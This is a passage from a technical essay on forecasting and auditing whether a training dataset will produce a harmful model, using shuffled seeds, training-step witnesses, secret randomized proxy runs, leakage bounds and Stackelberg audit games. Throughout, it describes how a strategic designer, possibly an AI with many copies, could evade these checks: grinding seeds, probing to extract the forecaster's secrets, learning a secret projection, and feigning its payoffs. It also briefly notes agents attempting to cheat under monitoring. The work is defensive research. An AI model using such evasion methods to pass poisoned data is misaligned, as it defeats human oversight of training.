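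Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed tying the seed to the data in this way. They wanted a trainer to be able to prove which data had produced a model, so they had to prevent the trainer from constructing a second, innocent-looking dataset that would lead to the same weights. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, added the outside draw. In their protocol, the trainer publishes a hash of every example, sorted alphabetically so that the original arrangement has no influence, and a public source of timestamped random bits then determines the training order. The new order for each epoch is a precaution based on LeDoux's results, in which even a random order had a strong effect when repeated.

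In the forecasting game, the designer has to choose the dataset D before the random choices r are made. Suppose a dataset produces a harmful model with one seed in a million. A designer who controls the seed can search for that one, but a designer who has to commit to the dataset first has only a one-in-a-million chance of getting it. The forecast therefore has to hold for nearly all orders, rather than for the worst possible one. A forecaster can gather evidence for this weaker claim by testing a few random seeds. The random number generator has to be trustworthy, because someone who tampers with its output can plant a backdoor.

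### Grinding

The version of Choi and colleagues has no outside draw. The seed is

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ s_rand)

where H is the hash function, d₁ to d_a are the examples, ∘ joins strings together, and s_rand is a 32-bit number that the trainer picks. They included s_rand so that honest trainers could run an experiment with several seeds. But it also lets a dishonest one calculate the seed for each of about 4.3 billion values of s_rand and keep the most convenient. If those aren't enough, changing a comma in the data gives 4.3 billion more. Cryptographers call this kind of search grinding.

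Grinding gives only slight control over the order. The chance that three particular examples all fall in the last 1% of a run is one in a million, so about 4,300 of the 4.3 billion seeds would put them there. For six examples the chance is one in a trillion, and probably no seed would put them all there. A designer could never sort the data completely by loss this way. Grinding is far more dangerous when a behavior varies a lot between seeds, as the failure rate did in the recipe for reasoning in Greek, because a designer could then find a bad seed with a few trial runs.

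An outside draw stops the search because the designer can't know the seed until the data is final. Any later change, even to a comma, requires a new submission and a new random draw. The reviewer has to count every submission, including those the designer withdraws after seeing the seed. Otherwise the designer could keep withdrawing and resubmitting until a convenient seed came up. If the draw uses a public source of randomness, the designer also doesn't have to trust the reviewer to draw fairly.

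### What shuffling leaves open

Even before fine-tuning, training can have several stages, each with its own data. Elgaar and Amiri mention OLMo 2, which has a long first stage followed by a shorter one with more high-quality text, and its successor Olmo 3, which adds a stage for long documents. Shuffling within each stage doesn't change the order of the stages, so a designer who supplies data for two of them can still decide what the model learns last. Choi and colleagues extend their scheme to this case by making a new seed for each dataset as it arrives, which works if each dataset is too large for anyone to find a convenient order by brute force. The order of the stages is still a deliberate choice, so the forecaster has to treat it as part of the submission and forecast the whole sequence. This is manageable because three stages have only six possible orders.

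Shuffling also doesn't change the order of the text within each piece. The pieces in the experiments of Elgaar and Amiri were 2,048 tokens long, enough for twenty examples of 100 tokens. The two-step derivation doesn't apply within a piece, because all its tokens contribute to a single gradient at the same parameters. Order still matters there because the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so swapping two passages changes which one it learns to predict from the other. A designer who writes long documents therefore still controls the order within them, and a training stage for long documents extends that control. Cutting the documents into shorter pieces would reduce it, but would also destroy what the model is supposed to learn from them. The forecaster can at least read this order in the documents, which don't show the order of the batches.

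In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its own training data during the run, so there is no complete dataset to commit to beforehand. Choi and colleagues say their scheme doesn't apply there.

Finally, a random order does not protect against data that is harmful in almost any order. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues list data poisoning as a limitation of their protocol for this reason. Shuffling does make the effect of such data somewhat easier to forecast. When Clarke and colleagues tested clean data that strengthens a backdoor, the effect seemed to depend on the number of poisoned examples in each batch. A random order keeps that number close to its average, so a forecast based on the mixture's proportions is more likely to be right.

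### Checking that the run matches the forecast

A forecast is no use if the trainer then uses different data or a different order. Repeating the whole run would reveal the change but double the compute.

Choi and colleagues found a test that takes much less computation. Language models are temporarily better at predicting text they have just trained on. The trainer saves copies of the model throughout the run, and the reviewer uses about 1% of the data to check that each copy shows this advantage on the text that came just before it. The checks add about 1.3% to the computation used for training. But a reviewer can only test text that they know about. When Choi and colleagues added undeclared text to one segment of a run, this test didn't detect it. Retraining the segment did reveal the addition, but the reviewer has to know which segment to retrain, and a modest amount of extra data in a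 few segments would go undetected. They say the method can't yet detect an inserted backdoor.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record every step instead. Before each step, their program stores fingerprints of the model's parameters and the optimizer's state, along with a hash of the batch. After the step, it stores new fingerprints. It signs each record and links it to the previous one, so the trainer can't edit the record later, and each step has to start from the parameters the last one ended with. The program decides whether to replay a step only after that step's record is final, using a pseudorandom number that selects 1% of steps. It replays a step by repeating the calculation with the declared training code and comparing the results. A reviewer can also compare the recorded batches with the order that the seed requires.

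For a model with 2.02 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long as usual and needed at most 1.11 times as much memory. If a replay always exposes undeclared data, the chance that k altered steps all escape is 0.99^k. A trainer who alters one step is caught 1% of the time, compared with 63% for 100 steps and 99% for 459, so the method is best at catching tampering that is spread over many steps. Liu and Sharma found detection rates close to these predictions for undeclared data. Each run also needs a new single-use number, and an abandoned run counts as a failure. These rules prevent grinding, in which a trainer keeps repeating the run until the replays miss every altered step.

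The mathematical guarantee is much weaker against someone who alters the weights directly. A fingerprint is shorter than the weights it summarizes, so some changes to the weights leave it the same. For those changes, a replay relies on comparing one randomly chosen weight. If the trainer can hide a change in 1,000 of two billion weights, the chance of catching it at any one step is

0.01 × 1,000 / 2,000,000,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁹

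In practice the fingerprint did better than this. Liu and Sharma tried to optimize harmful changes that would leave the fingerprint the same in a model with 100 million parameters, but the fingerprint still detected every resulting change they report.

The method also requires trust in software that runs on the trainer's computer. Liu and Sharma use a deliberately obscured program to sign the records, and assume that the trainer can't imitate or modify it. This is a strong assumption when the trainer has full control of the machine, particularly if the trainer is a capable AI system. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues avoid it by attaching a cryptographic proof to every training step, which anyone can check in about 10 milliseconds without seeing the data or the weights. But for a small image classifier, producing the proof for one step on a single image took between 48 and 328 seconds, depending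 on the numerical precision, so the approach is far too slow for large language models.

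## Secret and randomized proxy runs

Shuffling the data in the target run stops the designer from choosing its order. The forecaster can also make some of the choices in the forecast at random after the dataset arrives, and keep them secret. The designer then knows what kind of test the forecaster will run on the dataset, but not the exact test.

### What the forecaster can draw

Most forecasting methods involve choices that could reasonably go several ways.

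| Choice | How to draw it | Cost of a new draw |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and batch order of the proxy | A new seed | None, since every new dataset needs a new proxy run anyway |
| Size and family of the proxy | One model from a stock of pretrained ones | None until the stock runs out, then a pretraining run |
| Layers whose activations the method reads | A random subset | Almost none |
| Random projection, which reduces activations or gradients to fewer numbers | A new random matrix | Little |
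| Test prompts | A sample from a large pool | None until the pool runs out, then new prompts |

By Kerckhoffs's principle, a proxy run's random seed is a better secret than the method, because a leaked seed affects only the submissions that the forecaster judges with it, while a leaked method is compromised for every later submission. There are also far more seeds than methods. A designer who suspects that the forecaster uses one of ten published methods can look for a dataset that passes all ten, but can't check four billion seeds one by one.

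### When randomness helps

If the forecast has no random part, the designer needs a dataset that passes one known test. But if the forecaster picks one of 1,000 tests at random, a dataset that passes ten of them has only a 1% chance of passing the one picked. To do much better, the designer has to find a dataset that passes most of the tests.

The two datasets with equal averages, A = {(1, 1), (3, 3)} and B = {(1, 3), (3, 1)}, show both what randomness can do and where it fails. Suppose the forecaster draws two secret numbers a and b, reduces each example (x, y) to ax + by, and averages the results. Both datasets give 2a + 2b, whatever the draw. Now suppose the forecaster squares each result before averaging:

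A: 5a² + 10ab + 5b²

B: 5a² + 6ab + 5b²

These differ by 4ab, so any draw in which a and b are both nonzero distinguishes A from B. But the new summary depends only on the averages of x², xy and y², so two datasets that agree on all three will get the same forecast under every draw.

If all the draws share a blind spot, the miss probability is 1 and drawing again doesn't help. For example, every draw will miss a harm that appears only in models larger than any available proxy, or a trigger that appears in none of the prompts in the forecaster's pool. Even if one prompt in 10,000 in the pool contains the trigger, a random sample of 1,000 prompts will miss it about 90% of the time.

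In one well-studied problem, a learner needs randomness to withstand poisoned training data. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, consider an attacker who sees the training data and one test item, and may then change a small share of the training examples. Earlier work had shown that if no available classifier fits the data perfectly, such an attacker can push the error of any deterministic learner close to 100%. For example, suppose a learner must predict the toss of a nearly fair coin. If it always predicts the more common side in its training data, changing a few tosses reverses the prediction. If it instead predicts heads with a probability that rises gradually with the share of heads, the same changes have only a small effect. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that a randomized learner can keep its extra error to roughly the square root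 of the product of the poisoned share and a measure of the classifiers' flexibility.

They also proved that the learner can do equally well when the attacker sees its random choices. This result doesn't justify publishing a forecaster's seeds, because the proof assumes that the source of the data is fixed before the learner makes those choices and that the attacker changes only a limited share of the examples. Neither assumption holds for a designer who writes the whole dataset after seeing the seed.

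### The counting bound

Let d be the largest miss probability of any fixed harmful dataset. Suppose the forecaster makes one secret draw and reuses it for every submission. The designer may then be able to use earlier answers to choose later datasets.

Take a designer who submits up to k datasets and stops at the first pass. The plan is to submit D₁, then D₂ if the forecaster refuses D₁, and so on. Every answer before the last is a refusal, so the designer learns nothing that could change the plan and might as well write the whole list in advance. Each harmful dataset on the list passes with probability at most d, so

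Pr[a harmful dataset passes] ≤ d + d + … + d = k·d

A designer can learn more by also submitting harmless datasets and continuing after they pass. The second dataset can then depend on one answer, the third on two, and so on. There is one possible first dataset, two possible second ones, four possible third ones, and 2ᵏ − 1 in total. The designer can succeed only if at least one harmful dataset in this tree would pass, so

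Pr[a harmful dataset passes] ≤ (2ᵏ − 1)·d < 2ᵏ·d

If the forecaster returns scores, it reveals more. A score of b bits has 2ᵇ possible values, so m earlier scores have 2^(b·m) possible combinations, each leading to one choice of final dataset:

Pr[the final dataset is harmful and passes] ≤ 2^(b·m)·d

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, prove in general that if the earlier answers can take only N forms, those answers can raise the probability of a bad outcome by at most a factor of N.

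With d = 10⁻⁶, the bounds are as follows.

| What the designer does | Upper bound on success |
|---|---|
| Makes 10 submissions, stopping at the first pass | 0.00001 |
| Makes 10 submissions, learning from harmless passes | about 0.001 |
| Makes 20 submissions, learning from harmless passes | none |
| Receives two 8-bit scores, then makes a final submission | about 0.07 |
| Receives three 8-bit scores, then makes a final submission | none |

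"None" means that the formula gives more than 1 and so guarantees nothing. Most forecasters will probably leak their secrets more slowly than this, but a badly designed one can come close to the bound. Suppose the secret is a 20-digit binary number, and the forecaster misses only the harmful dataset that contains this number, so that d is just under 10⁻⁶. Suppose also that there are 20 odd but harmless datasets, one for each digit, and that each passes only if its digit is 1. A designer who submits all 20 learns the whole number, and the 21st submission is certain to succeed. The forecaster's record on ordinary data could still be perfect, because nobody else would submit those 20 datasets.

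The forecaster can remove this problem by drawing new secrets for every submission. Earlier answers then give information only about secrets no longer in use, so each harmful submission passes with probability at most d, whatever the designer has seen. The bound k·d holds even if the forecaster publishes every score and every past draw. The larger bounds matter only for secrets that the forecaster has to reuse because they are hard to replace, such as pretrained models and carefully written prompts.

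### Reusing a hidden test set

Statisticians have the same difficulty with a holdout set, the examples an analyst keeps aside to check a finished model. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples and 10,000 measurements for each example. The measurements were random noise, and the labels were coin tosses. The analyst chose 500 measurements that seemed to correlate with the label in both sets and combined them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the holdout set was over 63%, although no classifier could be expected to do better than 50% on new examples. The analyst was following a common procedure and wasn't trying to cheat.

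Their remedy, Thresholdout, compares a result on the training set with the same result on the holdout set. If the two are close, it returns the training result, which the analyst already knows. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the holdout result with some noise added and deducts one from a budget. With n holdout examples, Thresholdout can answer exponentially many questions in n, as long as the number of disagreements stays well below n². It prevented the false result in the simulation, although the simulation used less noise than the proof requires.

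A forecaster could use Thresholdout with secret test prompts. The designer trains a public proxy and measures its rate of bad answers on public prompts. The forecaster then checks whether the rate is similar on the secret prompts. Thresholdout's guarantee covers only the proxy's average behavior over the pool of prompts, so it doesn't cover a rare trigger or a difference between the proxy and the target.

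Dwork and colleagues also show that an answer leaks little if the designer could have predicted it. Suppose nearly all submissions pass, and the forecaster draws new secrets after the second refusal. Over 100 submissions, the designer's choices can then depend only on whether and when a first refusal has occurred, which leaves 5,050 possible datasets instead of 2¹⁰⁰. With d = 10⁻⁶, the chance of a miss is at most about 0.5%. If the false-alarm rate is 5%, the forecaster would need new secrets about every 40 honest submissions.

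Blum and Hardt (2015) use a similar argument in *The Ladder* to protect the scores in machine-learning competitions. They first describe an attack that requires no machine learning. A competitor submits sets of random guesses at the hidden labels, keeps the sets that score above 50%, and takes their majority vote for each label. By a rough calculation, with 1,000 submissions and 4,000 labels, the vote gets about 61% of those labels right, while the competitor's accuracy on any other data stays at 50%.

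Blum and Hardt's mechanism, the Ladder, shows a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Scores between 0 and 1 can improve by a margin of 0.01 at most about 100 times, so the competitor learns little from thousands of submissions. The worst-case error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, rather than with the square root as on an ordinary leaderboard. When Blum and Hardt re-scored 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition, the ranking hardly changed, so honest competitors would have lost little from the reduced feedback, at least in that competition.

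This protection is much weaker if the evaluator reports several scores at once. Allouah and Duchi (2026) proved in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that the test set size needed for k submissions grows with log k if the number of criteria is fixed, but with √k once there are more than a constant times log k criteria. They also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks with up to ten criteria, using thousands of submissions. When the attacker saw only new record scores, its final entry placed first on the reused test data but not on held-out data in 49% of trials. This rose to 95% when the attacker also saw a breakdown by task for each submission that was not clearly worse than an earlier one. A forecaster who reports separate scores for flattery, deception and insecure code gives this richer kind of feedback.

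Any such defense also works for only a limited number of questions. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, proved that no efficient algorithm with n samples can accurately answer more than about n² questions if each question may depend on earlier answers. The proof relies on a standard cryptographic assumption, but when the data has enough dimensions, the limit holds without that assumption, even for algorithms with unlimited computation. Their attacker uses the answers to reconstruct the sample, then asks a question for which that sample is misleading. Known methods can answer about n² questions, so the limit is close to exact.

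For 100 hidden items, n² is 10,000. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organizers of ARC Prize, an AI reasoning competition, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, and they acknowledged a risk of overfitting. The theorem doesn't show that the ARC scores were wrong, because it omits constants and assumes a single determined attacker.

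### Learning a secret projection

A secret random projection is a linear sketch, a method for summarizing long lists of numbers. A sketch multiplies a vector x of n numbers by a matrix M with k rows, and estimates a property of x, such as its length, from the k numbers in Mx. Because k is smaller than n, some vectors of large length give Mx = 0, so their estimated length is zero. A vector chosen before M is drawn at random is very unlikely to be one of them. A forecaster could use a sketch to estimate how far a dataset's average activations are from those of ordinary data.

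*How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* (Hardt and Woodruff, 2012) proved that a designer can find these invisible vectors from the answers alone. Random vectors that the sketch classifies as long tend to point slightly toward the directions that M can detect, and combining many of them gives one such direction almost exactly. The designer can repeat this until nearly all the directions are known, then choose a vector perpendicular to them. The number of queries needed is polynomial in k, and the method works for any matrix with even slightly fewer rows than x has numbers.

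*No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* (Cohen and Stemmer, October 2026) gives the number of queries much more precisely. If the designer chooses all the queries in advance, a good sketch with k rows can answer a number of them exponential in k. If each query can depend on earlier answers, any fixed matrix fails after about k² queries, and close to half of the answers in some batch are then wrong. This holds even if the defender has unlimited computing power, knows the attack and changes its answering rule after every query. For a sketch with 1,000 rows, k² is a million. More precise answers reveal the matrix sooner, and if the sketch has to be accurate to about 3%, the number of queries falls to the order of 1,000.

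Replacing the matrix is usually difficult because the user of a sketch often no longer has the original data. As Hardt and Woodruff point out, nobody can apply a new matrix to a vector they know only through its old sketch. A forecaster has the whole dataset and can draw a new matrix for each submission, so these attacks are a reason to replace the matrix rather than to abandon projection.

### Making a reused secret last longer

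If new secrets are expensive, differential privacy can make the old ones last longer. It is a guarantee that changing one record in a database hardly affects the distribution of an algorithm's output. For any two databases S and S′ that differ in one record, and any set T of outputs,

Pr[𝒜(S) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[𝒜(S′) ∈ T] + δ

Here ε and δ are small numbers, so someone who sees the output learns little about any one record. (This δ is unrelated to the miss rate of a forecast.) Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy*, proposed treating an algorithm's own random choices as the private database. They run many copies of an algorithm, each with its own secret seed, and repeat the previous answer until a noisy count shows that about half of the copies disagree with it. At that point they release a noisy median of the copies' answers.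 The number of copies needed grows only with the square root of the number of times the answer changes, whereas using each copy for one answer would require as many copies as answers.

This is a poor way to protect the seeds of proxy runs. For 10,000 submissions with changing answers, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the forecaster would have to run about 100 copies on every submission, or a million runs. Drawing a fresh seed each time requires only 10,000. But the method could work well for test prompts. The forecaster would write about 100 secret sets of prompts instead of 10,000, and questioning a trained proxy takes much less computation than training it. Most of the sets must still be able to reveal the harm, because adding noise helps keep the sets secret but doesn't help them detect a harm they all miss.

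### Rules for submissions and feedback

A forecaster could apply these results as follows:

1. Accept a final dataset before drawing anything, and count withdrawn submissions.
2. Draw a new seed, projection and set of layers for every submission.
3. Return only "pass" or "refuse" for any part of the forecast that uses a secret again.
4. Replace reused prompts and proxies after a fixed number of unexpected answers.
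5. Limit the total number of submissions so that k·d stays acceptably small.

The limit has to cover everyone who shares information with the designer. Blum and Hardt note that a separate leaderboard for each team works only if competitors don't open several accounts. If the designer is an AI, it could have hundreds of copies, so the forecaster should count all their submissions toward a single limit.

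Honest designers need to know why their data failed, and these rules allow the forecaster to tell them. If all the secrets were fresh, the forecaster can release the full results, including the trained proxy. If it releases a reused prompt, it has to stop using it. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for testing language models, in which developers submit their models before seeing the tasks, and the organizers publish the tasks and scoring code afterwards. Publishing past draws would also let designers check that the forecaster followed its own rules.

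### The cost of using different proxies

All these bounds assume that d is small, which tests on ordinary data can't establish. The forecaster can lower d by running several proxies on each submission and refusing it if any proxy shows the harm. If every harmful dataset had an independent 86% chance of showing its effect in each proxy, seven proxies would bring d down to about 10⁻⁶. But if each proxy also raised a false alarm on 4% of harmless datasets, the forecaster would refuse about 25% of them. If one harmful dataset never showed its effect in any proxy, d would be 1.

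Randomness can also make the forecast worse, because a proxy that differs from the target is often less accurate. Wang and colleagues found that the ranking of datasets depended most on the learning rate and was fairly stable when they changed other settings, such as batch size. A forecaster could therefore vary the batch size with little loss of accuracy, but would have to be careful with the learning rate. The effect of the proxy's size depends on the task. When Khaddaj and colleagues used image models up to 1,000 times smaller to estimate the influence of ImageNet examples, the correlation with retraining fell only from 0.21 to 0.19. When they used small language models to choose training data for a larger one, the benefit began to fall once the small model used a quarter of the larger model's compute.

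Changing the proxy's model family can weaken the forecast much more. The earlier rates for subliminal preferences were 86% within one OLMo model and 14% between OLMo and Pythia. At those rates, a forecaster who switched from always using a copy of the target to using the other family half the time would raise the chance of missing such a preference from 14% to 50%. The switch could still be worthwhile if the designer had chosen data that looks harmless in a copy of the target, so the best mixture of proxies depends on what the designer is likely to submit.

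## Game models of a forecaster and a strategic designer

The best mixture of proxies depends on what the designer will submit, but a designer who knows the mixture will choose their data in response to it. A Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, deals with this circularity by fixing who moves first. The leader commits to a strategy, and the follower sees it and makes the best reply, so the leader judges each strategy by the reply it will provoke.

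A forecaster whose method is public is the leader in the game. It can commit to a probability of running each test, so the designer knows these probabilities but not which test their dataset will get. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013) favor this kind of model in *Audit Games* because, following Kerckhoffs's principle, an audit should still work when everyone knows the procedure.

### Spam filters

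Much of the early work was on spam, where the email corresponds to the submitted dataset and the filter to the forecasting method. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) assigned gains and losses to both sides. The spammer gained 20 points for each spam email that got through and lost one point for each word added to it. An ordinary filter missed 94 of 481 spam emails, and it missed all 481 once the spammer could add words chosen to fool it. A new filter that computed the spammer's best changes and allowed for them missed 93 and blocked none of the 2,412 legitimate messages.

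The recovery is impressive, but the new filter had the advantage of moving last. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, the filter and the spammer never reached an equilibrium. The filter's performance alternated between two levels because words the spammer abandoned in one round became useful again in the next. A forecaster that patches its method after every failure could get stuck in the same cycle.

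The spammer in this model knew the filter completely. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called that assumption unrealistic, but they also gave efficient algorithms for learning enough about a simple filter to get past it.

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, had the filter commit first. Their filter's parameters w solve

w* = argmin_w max_{D ∈ R(w)} loss(w, D)

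where R(w) is the set of altered emails that suit the sender best once w is public. The maximum means that if several replies suit the sender equally well, the filter prepares for the most damaging one. But it doesn't prepare for replies that would hurt the filter without helping the sender. Spammers want profit, and a filter designed against pure malice may lose accuracy for no reason.

Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on old email and tested them on later email from four collections. Their best Stackelberg filter did significantly better than one designed for a purely hostile sender in 48 comparisons and worse in 9. Compared with a filter that assumed both sides move at once, it did better in 16 and worse in 14. None of the real spammers had seen any of these filters, so the tests show how well each filter coped with the general drift of spam over time, but not how it would do against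 a sender who adapted to it.

### Patrols and the two-check example

Those filters are fixed once they are public, but the leader in a security game can randomize, as a guard does by varying a patrol. In 2006 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed how to calculate the best probabilities for the leader to use. For each possible attack, the defender considers the probabilities that would make that attack the attacker's best choice, and finds the ones most favorable to the defender. The defender then uses the best of these results. The calculation for each attack is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. According to *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018), Los Angeles airport began to randomize its road checkpoints with such a system in 2007, and the US Federal Air Marshal Service has used one since 2009.

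Suppose a forecaster can run only one check per submission and knows of two kinds of harmful data. Check 1 finds kind A 90% of the time and never finds kind B. Check 2 finds kind B 60% of the time and never finds kind A. If the forecaster always runs the same check, the designer submits the kind that check never finds and succeeds every time.

Let the forecaster instead run check 1 with probability p, drawn secretly after the data arrives. Its chances of catching each kind are

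A: 0.9p

B: 0.6(1 − p)

The designer will submit whichever kind has the lower chance of being caught. If the forecaster chooses its check by coin toss (p = 0.5), the chances are 45% for A and 30% for B, so the designer submits B. Raising one chance lowers the other, so the forecaster does best when they are equal, at p = 0.4. It then catches either kind 36% of the time. It runs the better check less often because that check needs fewer runs to reach the same catch rate.

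The same reasoning works for n kinds of data, if each has its own check that finds it at a rate r_i and finds nothing else. The best equal chance of detection is

c = 1 / (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_n)

In *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016), the side that produces the data also chooses its strategy at random. A designer who already knows the forecaster's probabilities gains nothing by randomizing, because some single kind of data is always at least as good for the designer as any mixture.

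A 36% chance of detection leaves a 64% chance of a miss, which is too high for a sound forecast. Detection at that rate can still be useful if the designer has something to lose from being caught.

### Audits and deterrence

Audit games add a penalty to the security game. Blocki and colleagues use the example of a hospital that checks whether its staff look at patients' records without a good reason. The hospital can inspect only some records, but it can also decide how severely to punish a violation. The model can include the option of committing no violation.

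If success is worth G to the designer, getting caught costs L, and the chance of detection is c, the expected gain from submitting harmful data is

(1 − c)G − cL

The designer's expected gain is positive only if the probability of detection, c, is below G/(G + L). With G = 1 and L = 2, the threshold is one third. At 36% detection, just above the threshold, the designer expects to lose 0.08 and does better not to try. The coin toss detects B only 30% of the time, so the designer expects to gain 0.1. The mixture deters the designer only if p is between about 0.37 and 0.44.

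This forecast works by deterrence. It would pass most of the harmful data it received, but a designer with these payoffs would not send any. A sound forecast would stop nearly all harmful data whatever the designer's payoffs.

Deterrence also requires the forecaster to keep its commitment. If deterrence works, the checks never find anything, and the forecaster will be tempted to save money by skipping them. A designer who suspects this has a reason to try again, which gives the forecaster another reason to publish its past draws.

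In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study an agency that announces how often it will audit each kind of claim for benefits. They judge a policy by the worst equilibrium among the claimants, and prove that in some cases no policy is exactly optimal. In one of their examples, claimants gain by lying if the chance of an audit is below 25%. At exactly 25% they are indifferent, so in the worst equilibrium they lie. Because audits cost money, the agency wants the lowest rate above 25%, but no such rate exists. In practice, the agency can leave a margin above 25%, as the forecaster should above one third.

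Das and colleagues also prove that raising the penalty never hurts the agency or the claimants. Blocki and colleagues lower the defender's payoff when punishment is severe, because fear of fines can make a workplace less productive. The more cautious view seems right for a forecaster, because forecasts have false alarms, while audits in the model of Das and colleagues never accuse an honest claimant. If passing is worth 1 to an honest designer, the false-alarm rate is 5%, and the penalty is L, the designer expects 0.95 − 0.05L from submitting. A penalty above 19 would drive honest designers away. The forecaster should therefore confirm a refusal, for example by training on the data in isolation, before anyone imposes a heavy penalty.

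### Unknown payoffs

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) notes that Brückner and Scheffer's game assumes the defender knows the adversary's costs and possible actions perfectly. Sinha and colleagues say that nobody knows a game's parameters with certainty, and that most systems in use ignore this uncertainty.

The 40/60 mixture makes the lower detection rate as high as possible whatever the designer's payoffs are, but whether it deters the designer depends on those payoffs. If success is worth 2 instead of 1, the detection threshold for deterrence rises to one half, and the designer expects to gain 0.56 by trying.

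A forecaster might face designers of both sorts. *Playing games for security*, by Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, gives an algorithm for leaders who are unsure which type of adversary they face. Suppose 90% of designers value success at 1 and 10% value it at 2. The mixture deters the first group, but designers in the second group who submit harmful data still get it through 64% of the time.

The forecaster could try to learn the payoffs by watching what designers do. In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) show that a follower can exploit this learning by behaving as if its payoffs were different, and can always compute a nearly optimal set of false payoffs to imitate. A designer who wants to get B through might begin by submitting only A, so that the forecaster concludes that this designer has no interest in B and runs check 1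 more often.

A larger budget is a safer remedy. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the audit model to several inspections at once. In the example, running both checks on every submission would catch B 60% of the time and A 90% of the time, which would deter even the designer who values success at 2. The forecaster could also offer a reward. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) considers leaders who promise payments that depend on the outcome. With one check, a payment of more than 0.56 for harmless data would make honesty the better choice for that designer. The developer would have to withhold the payment until tests of the trained model showed that the data was harmless.

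### Designers who don't mind getting caught

Deterrence has no effect on a designer who doesn't know that their data is harmful, so the forecaster still has a 64% chance of missing that data. This matters for automated researchers, which may produce harmful data just by revising until something passes.

It is also unclear what would count as a penalty for an AI system. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiments still made some attempts to cheat despite the prospect of detection, but the experiments didn't test deterrence and don't show how many attempts the monitoring prevented.

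Even a designer who dislikes getting caught may not calculate precisely. Sinha and colleagues describe models in which the attacker is more likely to choose better options but doesn't always choose the best one. For example, a designer might choose between A, B and harmless data with probabilities proportional to e raised to the expected gain. With gains of −0.08, −0.08 and 0, this designer would submit harmful data 65% of the time, while a designer who always chose the best option would submit only harmless data.

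### More than one round

The basic game has one round, but designers can usually try again. *Learning Bounded Rationality Models of the Adversary in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games* (Kar, Fang and colleagues, 2015) models attackers who adapt to their own past successes and failures. A designer can also learn the forecaster's secrets from repeated verdicts, but the forecaster can prevent this by drawing new secrets at random each round.

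Repeated attempts can undermine deterrence even with fresh draws. Suppose the designer keeps submitting harmful data until some of it passes. If every refusal lowers the designer's payoff by 2, the designer can expect 0.36/0.64, or about 0.56, refusals before the first success. The expected payoff is 1 − 2 × 0.56, or about −0.13, so the designer still does better not to try. Now suppose only the first refusal carries a penalty, perhaps because the penalty is a loss of reputation and the designer has none left to lose. The expected payoff becomes 1 − 2 × 0.36 = 0.28, and trying is worthwhile. To deter the designer, the penalty therefore has to apply to every refusal, or the first refusal has to end the designer's access, including access through other accounts or copies.

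### Which data the model allows

The game also needs a list of what the designer might submit, which can be too long as well as too short. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, argue that a filter trained against an unrestricted spammer becomes too pessimistic. In their example, a string of random letters got past a filter more easily than a reworded scam email did, but no spammer would send it because it contains no message. They require the altered email to stay similar to the original, as measured by the angle between the two texts' vectors.

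The restricted version generally did better than the unrestricted one in tests on emails and product reviews from later years. The main results are somewhat optimistic, because they use the best settings for each test year, which nobody could have known beforehand.

This restriction makes sense for spam because the email has to persuade a human reader. Copying it to a model of training data would be risky, because a designer has no original message to preserve and lists of numbers can pass on a trait without resembling any text that expresses it. If the forecaster assumes a limit the designer doesn't have to obey, the calculated detection rate will be too high.

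Another approach replaces the single worst-case attack with a probability distribution over attacks. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) reports that training against such a distribution can also protect a model from kinds of attack not used in training. This is encouraging for a forecaster who can't list every kind of harmful data, but protection on average over a distribution is weaker than soundness.

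### When a new kind of data appears

Suppose a designer discovers kind C, which neither check can find. The forecaster would still catch A or B 36% of the time, but the designer will now submit C and always succeed. The forecaster may not notice, because it will see no A or B and no refusals, just as it would if deterrence had worked.

The 36% is a minimax guarantee, which means that it comes from solving

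max_p min_{t ∈ T} c(p, t)

Here c(p, t) is the chance of catching kind t, and T is the list of kinds in the model. The minimum covers every kind in T but not C. Sinha and colleagues describe the same problem in computer security, where defenders often can't list every possible action and attackers exploit previously unknown flaws.

Adding C to the list helps less than one might expect. If a new check finds C half of the time, the formula for three kinds gives

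c = 1 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.6 + 1/0.5) ≈ 0.21

This is below one third, so the designer now expects to gain from any of the three kinds. The forecaster would have to raise the penalty from 2 to about 3.8 to deter the designer again. Even if all three checks were perfect, running one per submission would catch each kind only a third of the time. With the original payoffs, a single check per submission can therefore deter at most two kinds of data if each kind needs its own check.

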